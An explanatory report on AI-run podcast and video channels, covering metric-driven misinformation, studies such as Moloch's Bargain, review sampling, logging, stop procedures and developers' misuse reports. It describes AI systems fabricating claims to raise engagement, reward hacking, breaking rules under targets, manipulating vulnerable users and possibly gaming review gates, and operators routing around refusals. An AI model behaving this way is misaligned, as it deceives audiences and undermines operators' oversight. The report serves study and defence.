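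People did a lot of the work on these channels, but audience figures guided it closely. Tani found an internal dashboard that tracked the channels, labelled them "anti-Dem" and showed, for example, that 80% of one presenter's audience was over 55. Another presenter, who called himself Felmon, began by attacking Trump. When fewer of those videos did well, the channel stopped posting, and within weeks he was on New York Reports criticising Democrats. A business that follows its metrics can therefore end up producing political misinformation even when people make all the decisions. Global News had already reported on Canadian videos about western separatism that also used actors and AI scripts, and Aengus Bridgman of McGill University thought their main purpose was to make money from clicks.

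Using actors also bypassed YouTube's automatic disclosure labels, which are based on detecting synthetic images and voices. As The Next Web points out, a video of a real person reading an AI script contains neither. Such a video may mislead viewers more than an obvious avatar would, because the presenter's name, home and opinions can all be invented.

Chan told Tani that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts. He said it took no money from campaigns or other paid clients, used no synthetic presenters or automated spam, and had no connection with New York Reports. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that in September YouTube terminated 20 of the channels, including all 13 named in the original article, for violating its spam policies. Chan then called the coverage a "hit piece", described the videos as exposés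 of socialist politicians and said Virelox had 97 staff.

### How much autonomy the cases show

The table sets the networks side by side. Inception Point AI's row describes late 2025, before its retreat.

| Network | Who chooses subjects | Human work | Audience | Income | Discloses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Point AI | Staff, from AI-made lists; an agent for some biographies | Four content staff; review of hard news | 12 million downloads | About 5 cents per listener | Yes, by late 2025 |
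| Daily News Network | Apparently software | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Beatline | Follows a list of teams | Not known | 158,208 downloads in 30 days | Donations | No |
| Davis's channels | Davis | Two hours a day plus salaried teams | 2 million views a day | About $700,000 a year | Not reported |
| War-news channels | Not known | Apparently little checking | 1.8 billion lifetime views | Not known | No |
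| Fake US news channels | Not known | Not known | Up to about 300,000 views for the videos cited | Not known | Not reported |
| Ghost creators | Apparently staff, using audience data | Actors, writers and editors | 45 million views | Not known | None reported |

None of these cases demonstrates a complete channel agent. The speed and volume of Daily News Network's output make it the best evidence of publishing without human approval. But a simple program that rewrites every new article from a list of websites could do the same, and there is no evidence that the network adjusts its output when listeners lose interest. Inception Point AI's biography agent chose when to make an episode, but people had picked the format and reviewed the riskier results. Davis's and Chan's businesses adjust closely to audience figures, but people make those adjustments. The other cases are production lines whose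 design is uncertain.

Operators' own descriptions don't establish how their channels are run, since they change with the audience. When Chan was promoting the business on X, he credited its output to "AI + systems, heavy emphasis on the AI part". After a reporter asked about spam, he emphasised the staff. Both could be true, as 50 people can run a highly automated business, but neither description shows who decided to make a particular video, and only the operator has the records that would.

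### Estimates of scale

The two most widely quoted estimates count AI-made content, so they can't show how many channels are run by AI agents. The first is from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools and benefits from the publicity. According to PPC Land, Kapwing's researchers took the top 100 trending YouTube channels in every country, identified the AI slop channels by hand and looked up their audience figures on the tracking site Social Blade. The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reports that they found 278 such channels out of 15,000, with more than 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers.

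Kapwing's 278 channels make up just under 2% of leading channels. Its 20% figure refers to the videos that YouTube showed to a new user, not to all YouTube videos, as the Daily Dot's headline figure wrongly implies. Kapwing also estimated that the 278 channels earn $117 million a year, or about $420,000 each. This income figure is much less reliable than the views, because public view counts can't establish whether YouTube was paying a given channel at all. By June 2026, YouTube had terminated 16 of the listed channels, which had 4.7 billion views between them, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026).

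Trending lists also favour channels with popular videos over channels that publish many videos. The most-viewed slop channel in Kapwing's survey, India's Bandar Apna Dost, features a realistic monkey in human situations and had a little over 500 videos. Beatline publishes about four times that many episodes in a day. One person with a video generator could run Bandar Apna Dost, and the survey would count it the same way as a fully automated channel.

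The usual figure for podcasts is that AI may have made 39% of new feeds. It comes from the Podcast Index, an open directory of podcasts, through a Bloomberg report quoted in Techyes' *All the latest in AI ‘music’*. Of the 10,871 feeds created over about nine days, approximately 4,243 might have been AI-generated. Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones* reports a higher share over 24 hours, 45.7%, against 44.6% that were "likely legitimate". The Podcast Index uses AI to classify the feeds, and without a published error rate it is hard to know how many human podcasters with dull descriptions are misclassified.

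A new feed may also have no listeners, and a single operator can create hundreds. If Daily News Network had launched its 400 feeds during those nine days, they would have made up nearly a tenth of the AI total.

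## Choosing the agent's goal and testing what it does to the output

Whether an operator runs one channel or 400, it has to tell the agent what counts as success. Software can count views, but it can't count what many operators would say they want, such as viewers who learned something true about a shipwreck. So the operator makes views the agent's goal and hopes that pursuing them will also produce the results it can't count.

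### When the most-viewed video is the worst one

The operator's real aim is value (V), and the engagement metric is M. Judging V takes a person's time, so the agent picks the video x with the highest M(x), and the operator gets whatever V(x) that video has. This works as long as the things that raise M also raise V.

Suppose Lost Harbours, the hypothetical shipwreck channel, makes five versions of its video about the wreck on the beach. A maritime historian scores each out of ten for accuracy and interest.

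| Version | Views (M) | Historian's score (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads out the cargo list | 200 | 3 |
| Explains how the ship sank | 700 | 6 |
| Follows one survivor's letters | 1,500 | 8 |
| Presents a disputed mutiny as fact | 2,600 | 4 |
| Invents forty bodies and a cover-up | 6,000 | 0 |

In the first three versions, views and scores rise together, so an operator who had seen only those would have good reason to trust the view count. With all five available, the agent has more ways to raise the same metric, and it picks the cover-up, the worst of the five.

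Making more drafts has a similar effect. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains an invention like this, and the agent correctly predicts that it would get the most views. The agent would publish an invention about 5% of the time when choosing from five drafts, and about 63% of the time when choosing from a hundred. A reviewer who read a few drafts at random would probably see nothing wrong.

The operator can instead ask for the highest M among videos whose V is above some minimum. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines acceptable persuasion this way, as the largest change in a listener's belief that keeps a separate conduct score above a set level. With a minimum V of 6, Lost Harbours would publish the survivor's letters and give up 4,500 views, worth about $3.50 at YouTube's illustrative rate.

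A penalty is less reliable than a minimum, because enough views can outweigh it. If the operator deducted 2,000 views for each false claim, the cover-up video, which makes two, would lose 4,000 and still beat the letters by 500.

### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on whether language models drift this way is *Moloch's Bargain*, in which the Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) set up three simulated markets. A model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions in the first, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies in the second, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles in the third. The instructions for the posts were to get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

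For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different short biographies, who each gave their thoughts on the two versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the results in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* retrains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the other. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions.

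The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each training run took an hour or two on a single processor, so a small operator could afford to do the same.

The trained models became more popular. After text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's summary is the margin above 50% in this two-way choice, so it doesn't mean 7.5% more likes. To measure misconduct, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,024 outputs per task. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

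| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

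The most quoted result is the 188.6% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is a real change, and a channel that published a hundred posts a day would go from about two posts containing disinformation to five. But Llama's disinformation fell by 29% while its posts also became more popular, so becoming more popular didn't require more disinformation. The 16.3% rise in unsafe encouragement is about three posts, which is smaller than the difference between repeated runs of the detector on the untrained model's output.

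The disinformation measure also covers less than its name suggests. GPT-4o checked only whether an output contained a number that was missing from the source, so it would have passed a fabricated claim without numbers, such as an invented cover-up. In the published example, an article about a bombing in Quetta reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model wrote 80.

Some of the summary's other figures are misleading. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise comes from a Qwen model that gained 2.4 points. The general finding still holds, since trained models showed more misconduct than untrained ones in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but it is weaker than the summary's figures suggest.

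### What simulated audiences leave open

El and Zou simulated an audience from biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When they replaced the biographies with profiles of age, sex, education and income, populism and sales misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. How much a model misbehaves therefore depends partly on the audience it is optimised for, and nobody knows which of these audiences is closer to YouTube's.

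El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). The choices came from 38 people, who made about 25 each, so the result is less certain than if 925 people had made one choice each. It shows that the gain in appeal can carry over to people, but people may also mark down false claims they recognise, which GPT-4o-mini had little chance to do.

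Models may also misjudge what people enjoy. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with answers that models wrote to attract different levels of engagement. To attract more engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step reasoning, but the answers that real users upvoted stood out more for emotion and memorable phrasing. An agent that learns from real engagement figures could therefore become more provocative than one trained on a simulated audience.

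There is far better evidence from real people on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models. In one experiment, a second model picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. GPT-4o was also more persuasive when told to rely on facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

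When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. More likely, people respond to a large number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. If the same is true of videos, an accuracy limit would barely reduce an operator's metrics. But shipwreck videos compete for clicks, and an invented cover-up may do more to make a thumbnail attract clicks than to make a political argument persuasive.

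Companies already train models on real audience figures. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model trained on past click-through rates. In a ten-week test with about 35,000 advertisers, it raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The main results cover clicks and the number of ad variations, but not the accuracy of the text. Advertisers chose which texts to use, so the system had a review step that an agent running a channel lacks.

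### Feedback without retraining

Most channel agents never retrain their model, but the notes they keep on audience figures can alone cause the same drift. In 2024 Pan and colleagues studied a model that rewrote social media posts in response to engagement, with no change to the model. *COBALT* (2026) credits them among others with identifying *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model exploits vague or faulty feedback as it revises its own work. It also reports the problem in recent models on programming tasks.

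An agent that keeps its memory between tasks can keep repeating an exploit once it has found one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it, and kept their memory between games. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Two of the five models never used the trick in this set-up. A test that lasted one game would have missed most of this behaviour. A channel agent that records "the cover-up title worked" in its memory could repeat the idea for months, much as the Andon FM stations repeated their catchphrases.

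### Later tests and contrary results

Wei and colleagues ran the later test most similar to Moloch's Bargain, using records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and tried to convince a larger one, which played a juror. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, but the only substantive reward was the change in the juror's belief. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor's invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

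The study also compared remedies, which makes it more useful to an operator than Moloch's Bargain. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced them at first, but the effect faded with training, even though the model's written reasoning showed that it had noticed the rules. Training the model to spot its own fabrications made it nearly perfect at doing so but hardly changed its behaviour. Asking an agent to check its own script is therefore a poor safeguard unless something else blocks the scripts that fail.

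Penalties worked better, cutting forbidden tactics by more than half. Persuasion still improved by about 27% for the smaller model, compared with roughly 75% when Wei and colleagues rewarded persuasion alone. That smaller gain is a large disadvantage for an operator who competes with channels that have no such penalty.

Larger commercial models vary widely. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 40 workplace tasks in which breaking a rule would help to meet a target. Four of the tasks involved social media and moderation. In a version updated with 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no deliberate violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 63%. The tasks deliberately contain loopholes, so these rates don't predict how often an agent running a real channel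 would break rules. But they suggest that choosing a different model could matter more than rewording the goal.

The wording of an agent's goal can affect how it handles risk. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models on ambiguous safety reports at a fictional company. When told to maximise profitability, the models recommended telling the board in 61% of assessments, down from 74% without that instruction. In a follow-up with four models, a profit goal made them 8.3 points more likely to dismiss the risk. When the goal also mentioned safety, the increase was 6.4 points, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Adding "but be accurate" to "increase watch time" may therefore do little by itself to protect accuracy.

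Other results are more reassuring. Agents in *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, were told simply to maximise net income, and none messaged or colluded with its rival. But collusion is only one kind of misconduct, and an agent can invent a story about a shipwreck without anyone's help.

Raising the pressure may also gain the operator nothing. In *EAIR* (2026), customer service agents shared a $40 limit on compensation payments. Their combined actions broke a rule in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet targets, and in 26 under stronger pressure with warnings from a manager. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the agents met their target no more often under the stronger pressure (7.3% of the time in both cases).

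### A test before release

The first step is to write the goal as a metric with limits, and to put the limits where the agent can't relax them to improve the metric. For Lost Harbours, the goal might be to increase watch time using only scripts in which every name, date and number matches a saved source. Ordinary code can check the numbers, and a separate model can check the names and dates. Scripts that fail return to the agent or go to a person. In *EAIR*, nearly all the overspending came from several payments that were each within an agent's own authority, so an operator with several agents needs to apply shared limits to their combined total.

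The operator also needs evidence of quality that the agent never sees, such as a historian's scores, viewers' complaints and the number of corrections the channel has published. If the agent could read the complaint count, it might reduce complaints by choosing claims that nobody can check. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends keeping such independent evidence and deciding in advance what to do when it conflicts with the score. Complaints and corrections come only after publication, so a test before release has to rely mostly on accuracy checks.

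Then the operator compares the agent's work before and after it has adapted to feedback. The operator gives a fresh agent 500 topics and keeps the scripts. The agent then runs through several weeks of simulated publishing, with its memory on and a simulated audience supplying the figures. Afterwards, the operator gives it the same 500 topics again, and people who don't know which scripts came first check both sets. Because simulated viewers have different tastes from real ones, the operator should repeat the comparison once real figures have shaped the agent's notes.

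The number of scripts matters because serious faults are rare. At the rates that El and Zou measured for Qwen's posts, 100 scripts would contain about two with invented numbers before training and about five after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 500 scripts, the figures would be about eight and 24. An operator could decide beforehand to stop if 16 or more of the 500 scripts written after training contained invented numbers. If the rate had not changed, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred tests. If it had risen as El and Zou measured, the count would be below 16 less than once in twenty tests. Even one script that attributes an invented crime to a living person should be enough to stop the release.

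Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 scenarios, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of almost 9% in similar scenarios. An average can also hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, only 2% of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with everyone else. An agent that answers comments or calls therefore needs separate tests with lonely, credulous and very persistent people.

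Reading both sets of scripts would take about 33 hours at two minutes per script. An operator who earns 77 cents per thousand views is unlikely to do that, so the developer of the agent software is better placed to do most of this work. The developer could test common goals once, publish the failure rates and make the safer wording the default. Developers can also refuse some uses. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

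### Human creators have the same incentive

A YouTuber might reasonably object that none of this is new, as Adavia Davis's spider trick shows. According to *After One-Click Video* (2026), content farms were choosing subjects by advertising price and writing cheaply from templates more than ten years ago. If platforms pay for attention, people will invent cover-ups too, so a rule that applied only to agents would leave most of the problem unsolved.

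Agents speed up the search for content that scores well on the metric. *After One-Click Video* reports that a five-minute science video used to take five days to make, and that three to five can now be made in a day, with a person checking each one. That is 15 to 25 times as many attempts, which gives an agent more chances to find something that raises the metric for a bad reason. Without the person checking, the number could be much higher. Thousands of channels may also use the same model, so they could all discover the same trick, whereas human creators differ in what they are willing to do.

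Agents sometimes do better than people in this comparison. Some models resisted pressure to break rules in nearly every test, and many human creators would not. Agents are also much easier to test. For a few hundred dollars, plus the time to read the scripts, an operator can have an agent write about the same 500 wrecks before and after adding a reward for views, with no memory of the first attempt. An employer couldn't do this with a human scriptwriter, who would remember the first attempt.

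## Reviewing, logging and stopping an agent's output

Testing 500 scripts before release can catch an agent that has gone wrong, but a network that publishes 3,000 items a week produces another 500 in just over a day. After launch, the operator has to decide which items a person must review and how many of the rest to check. The operator must also be able to trace a mistake, correct it and stop the channel.

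### Which items need approval

The simplest rule is to review everything. According to Lviv Media Forum, Ukraine's Channel 24 treats all AI-generated material as unverified source content, and its editors check every piece before a person takes final responsibility for it. This is feasible for Radio Tel Aviv with Odelia AI's two hours a day, and for Wu with about nine short videos a week.

Even a complete review can miss errors if it happens at the wrong stage. In Marchiano's list of production steps for Odelia, a person edits the text before it is converted to speech, and nobody listens to the result before it airs. Reading is quicker than listening, and a script is easy to change, but an editor can't detect audio faults from the text. During development, the software sometimes distorted Odelia's voice or gave her a strange accent. An operator could automatically transcribe the finished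 audio and compare it with the approved script, which would catch repeated words and garbled sentences, though probably not an accent.

Translation creates a similar gap. Wu's agents translate each video into 14 or 15 languages, so 52 videos became roughly 750 versions. Wu reviews the videos but doesn't mention anybody checking the translations.

Inception Point AI published far too many episodes to review them all, so it sorted them by risk. In Podcast Business Journal's *Jeanine Wright*, the chief executive said that a person needed to listen to health advice, hard news and politics before release, and that health advice should draw on several sources. The 19 episodes that Indicator sampled averaged 10.6 minutes, so listening to a quarter of the 3,000 weekly episodes would take about 133 hours. Four content staff work about 160 hours a week between them, so they could only just have managed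 this if they did almost nothing else, although TheWrap thought it would be impossible.

The operator should sort finished scripts as well as topics, because a harmless subject can still contain a harmful claim. A gardening episode, for example, could recommend eating a poisonous berry. Lost Harbours could hold for review any script that names a living person, alleges a crime, gives safety advice or describes recent deaths. A separate program should do the sorting. Review delays publication, so an agent that pursues watch time could learn to mark its scripts as low-risk to get them published sooner.

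Breaking news also needs a minimum delay before publication. Wright said that Inception Point AI published an episode within 15 minutes of the arrest in the Charlie Kirk case. If the episode was average length, listening to it once would have left about four minutes to write, voice and check it. Waiting an hour would have lost some early search traffic but given somebody time to compare the script with several news reports.

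### What 300 clean checks can show

The operator can check a random sample of everything outside the review gates. Suppose a reviewer listens to 300 of a week's 3,000 episodes and finds no faults. Each episode had a one-in-ten chance of being sampled, so if 30 were faulty, the chance of missing all 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 30 were faulty, but can't conclude that none were.

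If a fraction *p* of items is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find no faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the fault rate of roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 checks. The table applies this to a week of 3,000 episodes, assuming 10.6 minutes per episode and reviewers who earn $20 an hour. The last column gives the 95% upper bound when the reviewer finds no faults.

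| Episodes checked | Reviewer hours | Review cost per published episode | Faulty episodes that could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 11 | 7 cents | About 145 |
| 300 | 53 | 35 cents | About 30 |
| 1,500 | 266 | $1.77 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 532 | $3.54 | None, if the reviewer misses nothing |

Inception Point AI said each episode cost $1 to make. At that rate, checking 300 episodes would have raised costs by about a third and required more than one full-time reviewer. Checking every episode would have required 13 full-time reviewers and cost three and a half times as much as production.

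Review costs even more relative to production when episodes are cheaper to make. Beatline Sports makes about 14,000 episodes a week at 5 cents each, or $700 a week. If they were as long as Inception Point AI's, checking 300 would cost about $1,060, more than making all 14,000. The upper bound on the fault rate would still be about 1%, or up to about 140 faulty episodes a week.

A bound of 1% may be acceptable for mispronounced names, but not for false accusations. To show that fewer than one episode in 10,000 contains a false accusation, a reviewer would need to check about 30,000 episodes and find none. That is ten weeks of the whole network's output. Serious faults therefore need a review gate, since sampling will rarely find them in time. The operator can add up checks from several weeks only while the agent stays the same, so a new model or a major change to the agent's memory restarts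 the count.

The sample also has to be random. If the agent picks the episodes, or knows in advance which ones a person will hear, it could take more care over those. Ordinary code should draw the sample after the agent has finished the week's episodes and before they go out. For a daily news show, which can't wait that long, the code could draw a sample each morning instead.

### Approval by habit

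These calculations assume that the reviewer notices every fault, but people who approve one item after another tend to stop looking closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*. The best figures come from programming, where users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

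That rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are safe. So Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on a practice project and had nothing of their own to lose, so an editor whose name is on a channel might well be more careful. But if a reviewer caught only 13.6% of faulty episodes, 300 clean checks would be consistent with about 220 faulty episodes a week instead of 30.

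Shorter shifts would help only a little, since testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. An operator would do better to test its own reviewers the same way. Each week it could add episodes with known faults to the review queue, block them from publication and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches half, the bound of 30 becomes about 60.

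People may also be more critical when they have fewer and larger decisions to make. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, compared with 3% of single requests. A plan offers more to disagree with, so attention is probably only part of the reason. The difference still supports Wu's practice of approving ideas before the agents make anything. Wu found that the agents were good at checking facts but couldn't tell whether a story would move anybody, so human judgement is useful at that stage. The script still needs checking, because it can contain false claims even when the idea is good.

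Operators can also get used to skipping review altogether. Resilient Cyber, citing other Anthropic research, reports that new users let Claude Code act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Some of that trust may be deserved, but a channel can run well for a year and then change models, so the operator should restore the approval gates after any major change.

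Wu had abandoned several earlier online projects and valued the agents partly because they kept working when Wu was busy or discouraged. That is an advantage, but it becomes dangerous if the software treats a lack of response as approval. The software should hold any item that nobody has reviewed and let it expire after a few days.

### A record of every item

When a viewer complains about a false claim, the operator needs to know where the claim came from and where else it appeared. For each item, a useful log includes saved copies of the sources, the prompts and drafts, the model version, any reviewer's decision and the addresses where the item was published. It should also include the audience figures that led the agent to choose the subject or title. If the fabricated cover-up on Lost Harbours began with a note that "conspiracy titles do well", the operator can use the log to find every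 other video based on that note.

Separate software should log each request and result as it happens, and the agent should not have permission to edit the log. The agent's memory file can't serve as this log, because the agent rewrites it and may leave out whatever it no longer treats as useful.

Linking an item to its source is easy. Palmvik runs an automated podcast in which software takes the newest written note that has no episode yet, makes one five-minute episode from it and links the two. Anyone who doubts an episode can start by checking its note. But the agent that does the research also searches the web, so the note won't contain the source of every claim. A full log would also save the pages the agent found. If the text for each episode came to 100 kilobytes, a network with 3,000 episodes a week would need only 300 megabytes of storage a week.

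The log also makes sampling more useful, because when a reviewer finds a fault, the operator can search for other episodes that used the same source or prompt. One fault in a sample of 300 episodes raises the upper bound on the fault rate only to about 1.6%, or 47 episodes a week, but the operator may find a dozen more in a few minutes by searching the log.

### Spending limits, corrections and stopping

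A spending limit works best when it is set outside the agent, for example on a prepaid card or in the model supplier's billing settings, because the agent can exceed a budget that is only stated in its prompt. The operator should also cap the number of items, since a spending limit does little to restrict output when production is cheap. A cap of $500 a day would allow 500 episodes at $1 each, but 10,000 at 5 cents each.

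Corrections are harder at scale. Asked why early episodes had no AI notice, Wright told Podcast Business Journal that Inception Point AI had so many episodes that it had to build a way to update them all automatically. This only partly excuses the company, which could have put notices on new episodes from the start. But an operator who finds a dangerous error in 400 episodes will face the same technical problem, and should have a tool for bulk updates ready beforehand.

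The operator should correct every version of the item, including translations and short clips, and state what was wrong. The operator also has to remove the false claim from the agent's memory and saved sources, or the agent may repeat it. A person should decide when to publish a correction, because an agent rewarded for watch time has no incentive to take down a popular video.

A channel can keep publishing after the operator switches off the model. If Lost Harbours had thirty finished videos scheduled on YouTube, they would still go public. To stop the channel, the operator also needs to withdraw the agent's permission to upload, cancel scheduled items, pause any advertisements the agent has bought and turn off programs that restart it. The last step is easy to forget. When Claude tried to stop broadcasting on its radio station, automated messages from Andon Labs kept it going. A radio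 station also needs a playlist that people have chosen in advance, so that stopping the agent doesn't leave silence.

Stopping quickly matters because a network with 3,000 episodes a week releases about 18 an hour. The operator can test the stop procedure on an ordinary day by giving the order and timing how long the last item takes to go out. Any reviewer should be able to give that order without finding the owner first. Some stops can be automatic, for example when the agent repeats a phrase too often or the reviewers' weekly fault count passes a preset limit. Restarting should require a person to find the cause and check a new sample.

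Apart from the reviewers' time, these measures require few resources. However, an operator who wants to deceive people will use a review gate to improve the deception. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a network linked to an Iranian opposition group had a committee approve its content and used an AI agent to impersonate a real activist in private conversations. With such operators, the developer may be the first outsider with a chance to intervene.

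### What developers forbid and what they find

AI developers' usage policies commonly forbid spam, impersonation and covert influence operations, in which somebody hides who is behind a political campaign. The developer can monitor requests for signs of these and warn, suspend or ban the customer. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Customers lodged 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them. The totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they don't show how many bans involved media channels. The successful appeals show that an honest operator can lose access to a developer's models by mistake and should plan for that.

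These policies are better at preventing deception than at preventing excessive output. A company that openly publishes 3,000 dull episodes a week isn't impersonating anyone, and it is debatable whether it is spamming. A single request may not be enough to identify abuse either. In Kenya, somebody asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political posts that would look like spontaneous public comment, and used the same method to promote shops. The request to disguise the posts as the work of ordinary people was better evidence of abuse than their number, because a legitimate campaign might also want 50 posts about electricity prices.

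The closest case to a channel agent in Anthropic's report is a false-news operation in Bangladesh. One person used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts from Claude. The output passed through online folders and became audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead. The operation needed very little human attention, but nothing in the case suggests that it adjusted to audience figures. Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

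The operator spread this work over 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches, or three or four per account if the operator divided them evenly, so no single account may have looked busy. But the program was called "fake_news_3.py", and a more careful operator would have chosen a less revealing name. Published misuse reports describe only the operations that developers caught, and Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases. These reports are good evidence of what operators do, but not of what share of operations developers find.

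A developer can sometimes see more of an operation than readers can. Anthropic traced about 70 news websites to one Claude account run by a French advertising agency. The sites had different names and invented reporters, and together they published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. To a reader, any one of them would have looked like a small local newsroom. Anthropic banned the account before the network had built a real audience.

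### Why a developer can miss a network

Operators often divide the work among several AI companies' models. Claude could not make images when the Bangladesh operation was running, so Anthropic thinks the operator used the image prompts with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an operation probably based in Russia used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. The company whose model makes the pictures may therefore never see the false story.

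A supplier may also see only a small part of the text. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes a supposed research institute whose promoters used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts. None of the articles on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 it sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. Investigators uncovered the articles by following links from the posts to the website. A partial view can be enough, but only if somebody at the supplier has time to investigate beyond its own service.

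Tips from others help fill the gaps. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a customer who had returned after an earlier ban. A tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led it to another customer, who used Claude to write pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The station broadcasts daily on FM, so the material was reaching listeners before Anthropic acted.

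Refusing a request may not stop an operation either. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the radio customer switched to claims from anonymous sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports also mentioned AI models running on the organisation's own computers.

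Such operators can use *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company that made the model has no account to suspend. It can train the model to refuse some requests before release, but users can undo this by retraining it. Small channels can use these models too, so stricter monitoring by large developers would mostly affect operators who stay with those developers for convenience or quality. It would also mean inspecting more of honest customers' work.

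A ban also does not affect output the customer has already saved. Accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) had asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage several social media platforms, and such code keeps working after the account closes. In Bangladesh, the ban stopped new stories from those 29 accounts, but it could not cancel videos already in YouTube's queue.

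## Labelling AI-made content and automated accounts

Once a video is public, viewers can learn where it came from only through the notices on the video and the account. On Lost Harbours, a content label would show that AI made the picture of the wreck, and an account label would show that a program uploaded the video. Neither label would show that the agent picked this wreck because similar videos had done well, or whom to contact if the story was false.

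### What YouTube counts as AI content

YouTube requires creators to disclose when they use AI to generate or meaningfully alter content that looks real. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* lists four cases: making a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, altering footage of a real event or place, showing a realistic scene that never happened, and generating music that is the main focus of the video. An earlier version of the policy, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, did not list music.

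Under the exceptions to the disclosure rule, creators don't have to disclose that AI came up with the idea, wrote the script, title or captions, or designed the thumbnail. They can also clone their own voice for narration without disclosing it. So an agent could choose a subject, write every word and publish the video without needing a label, provided the pictures were real.

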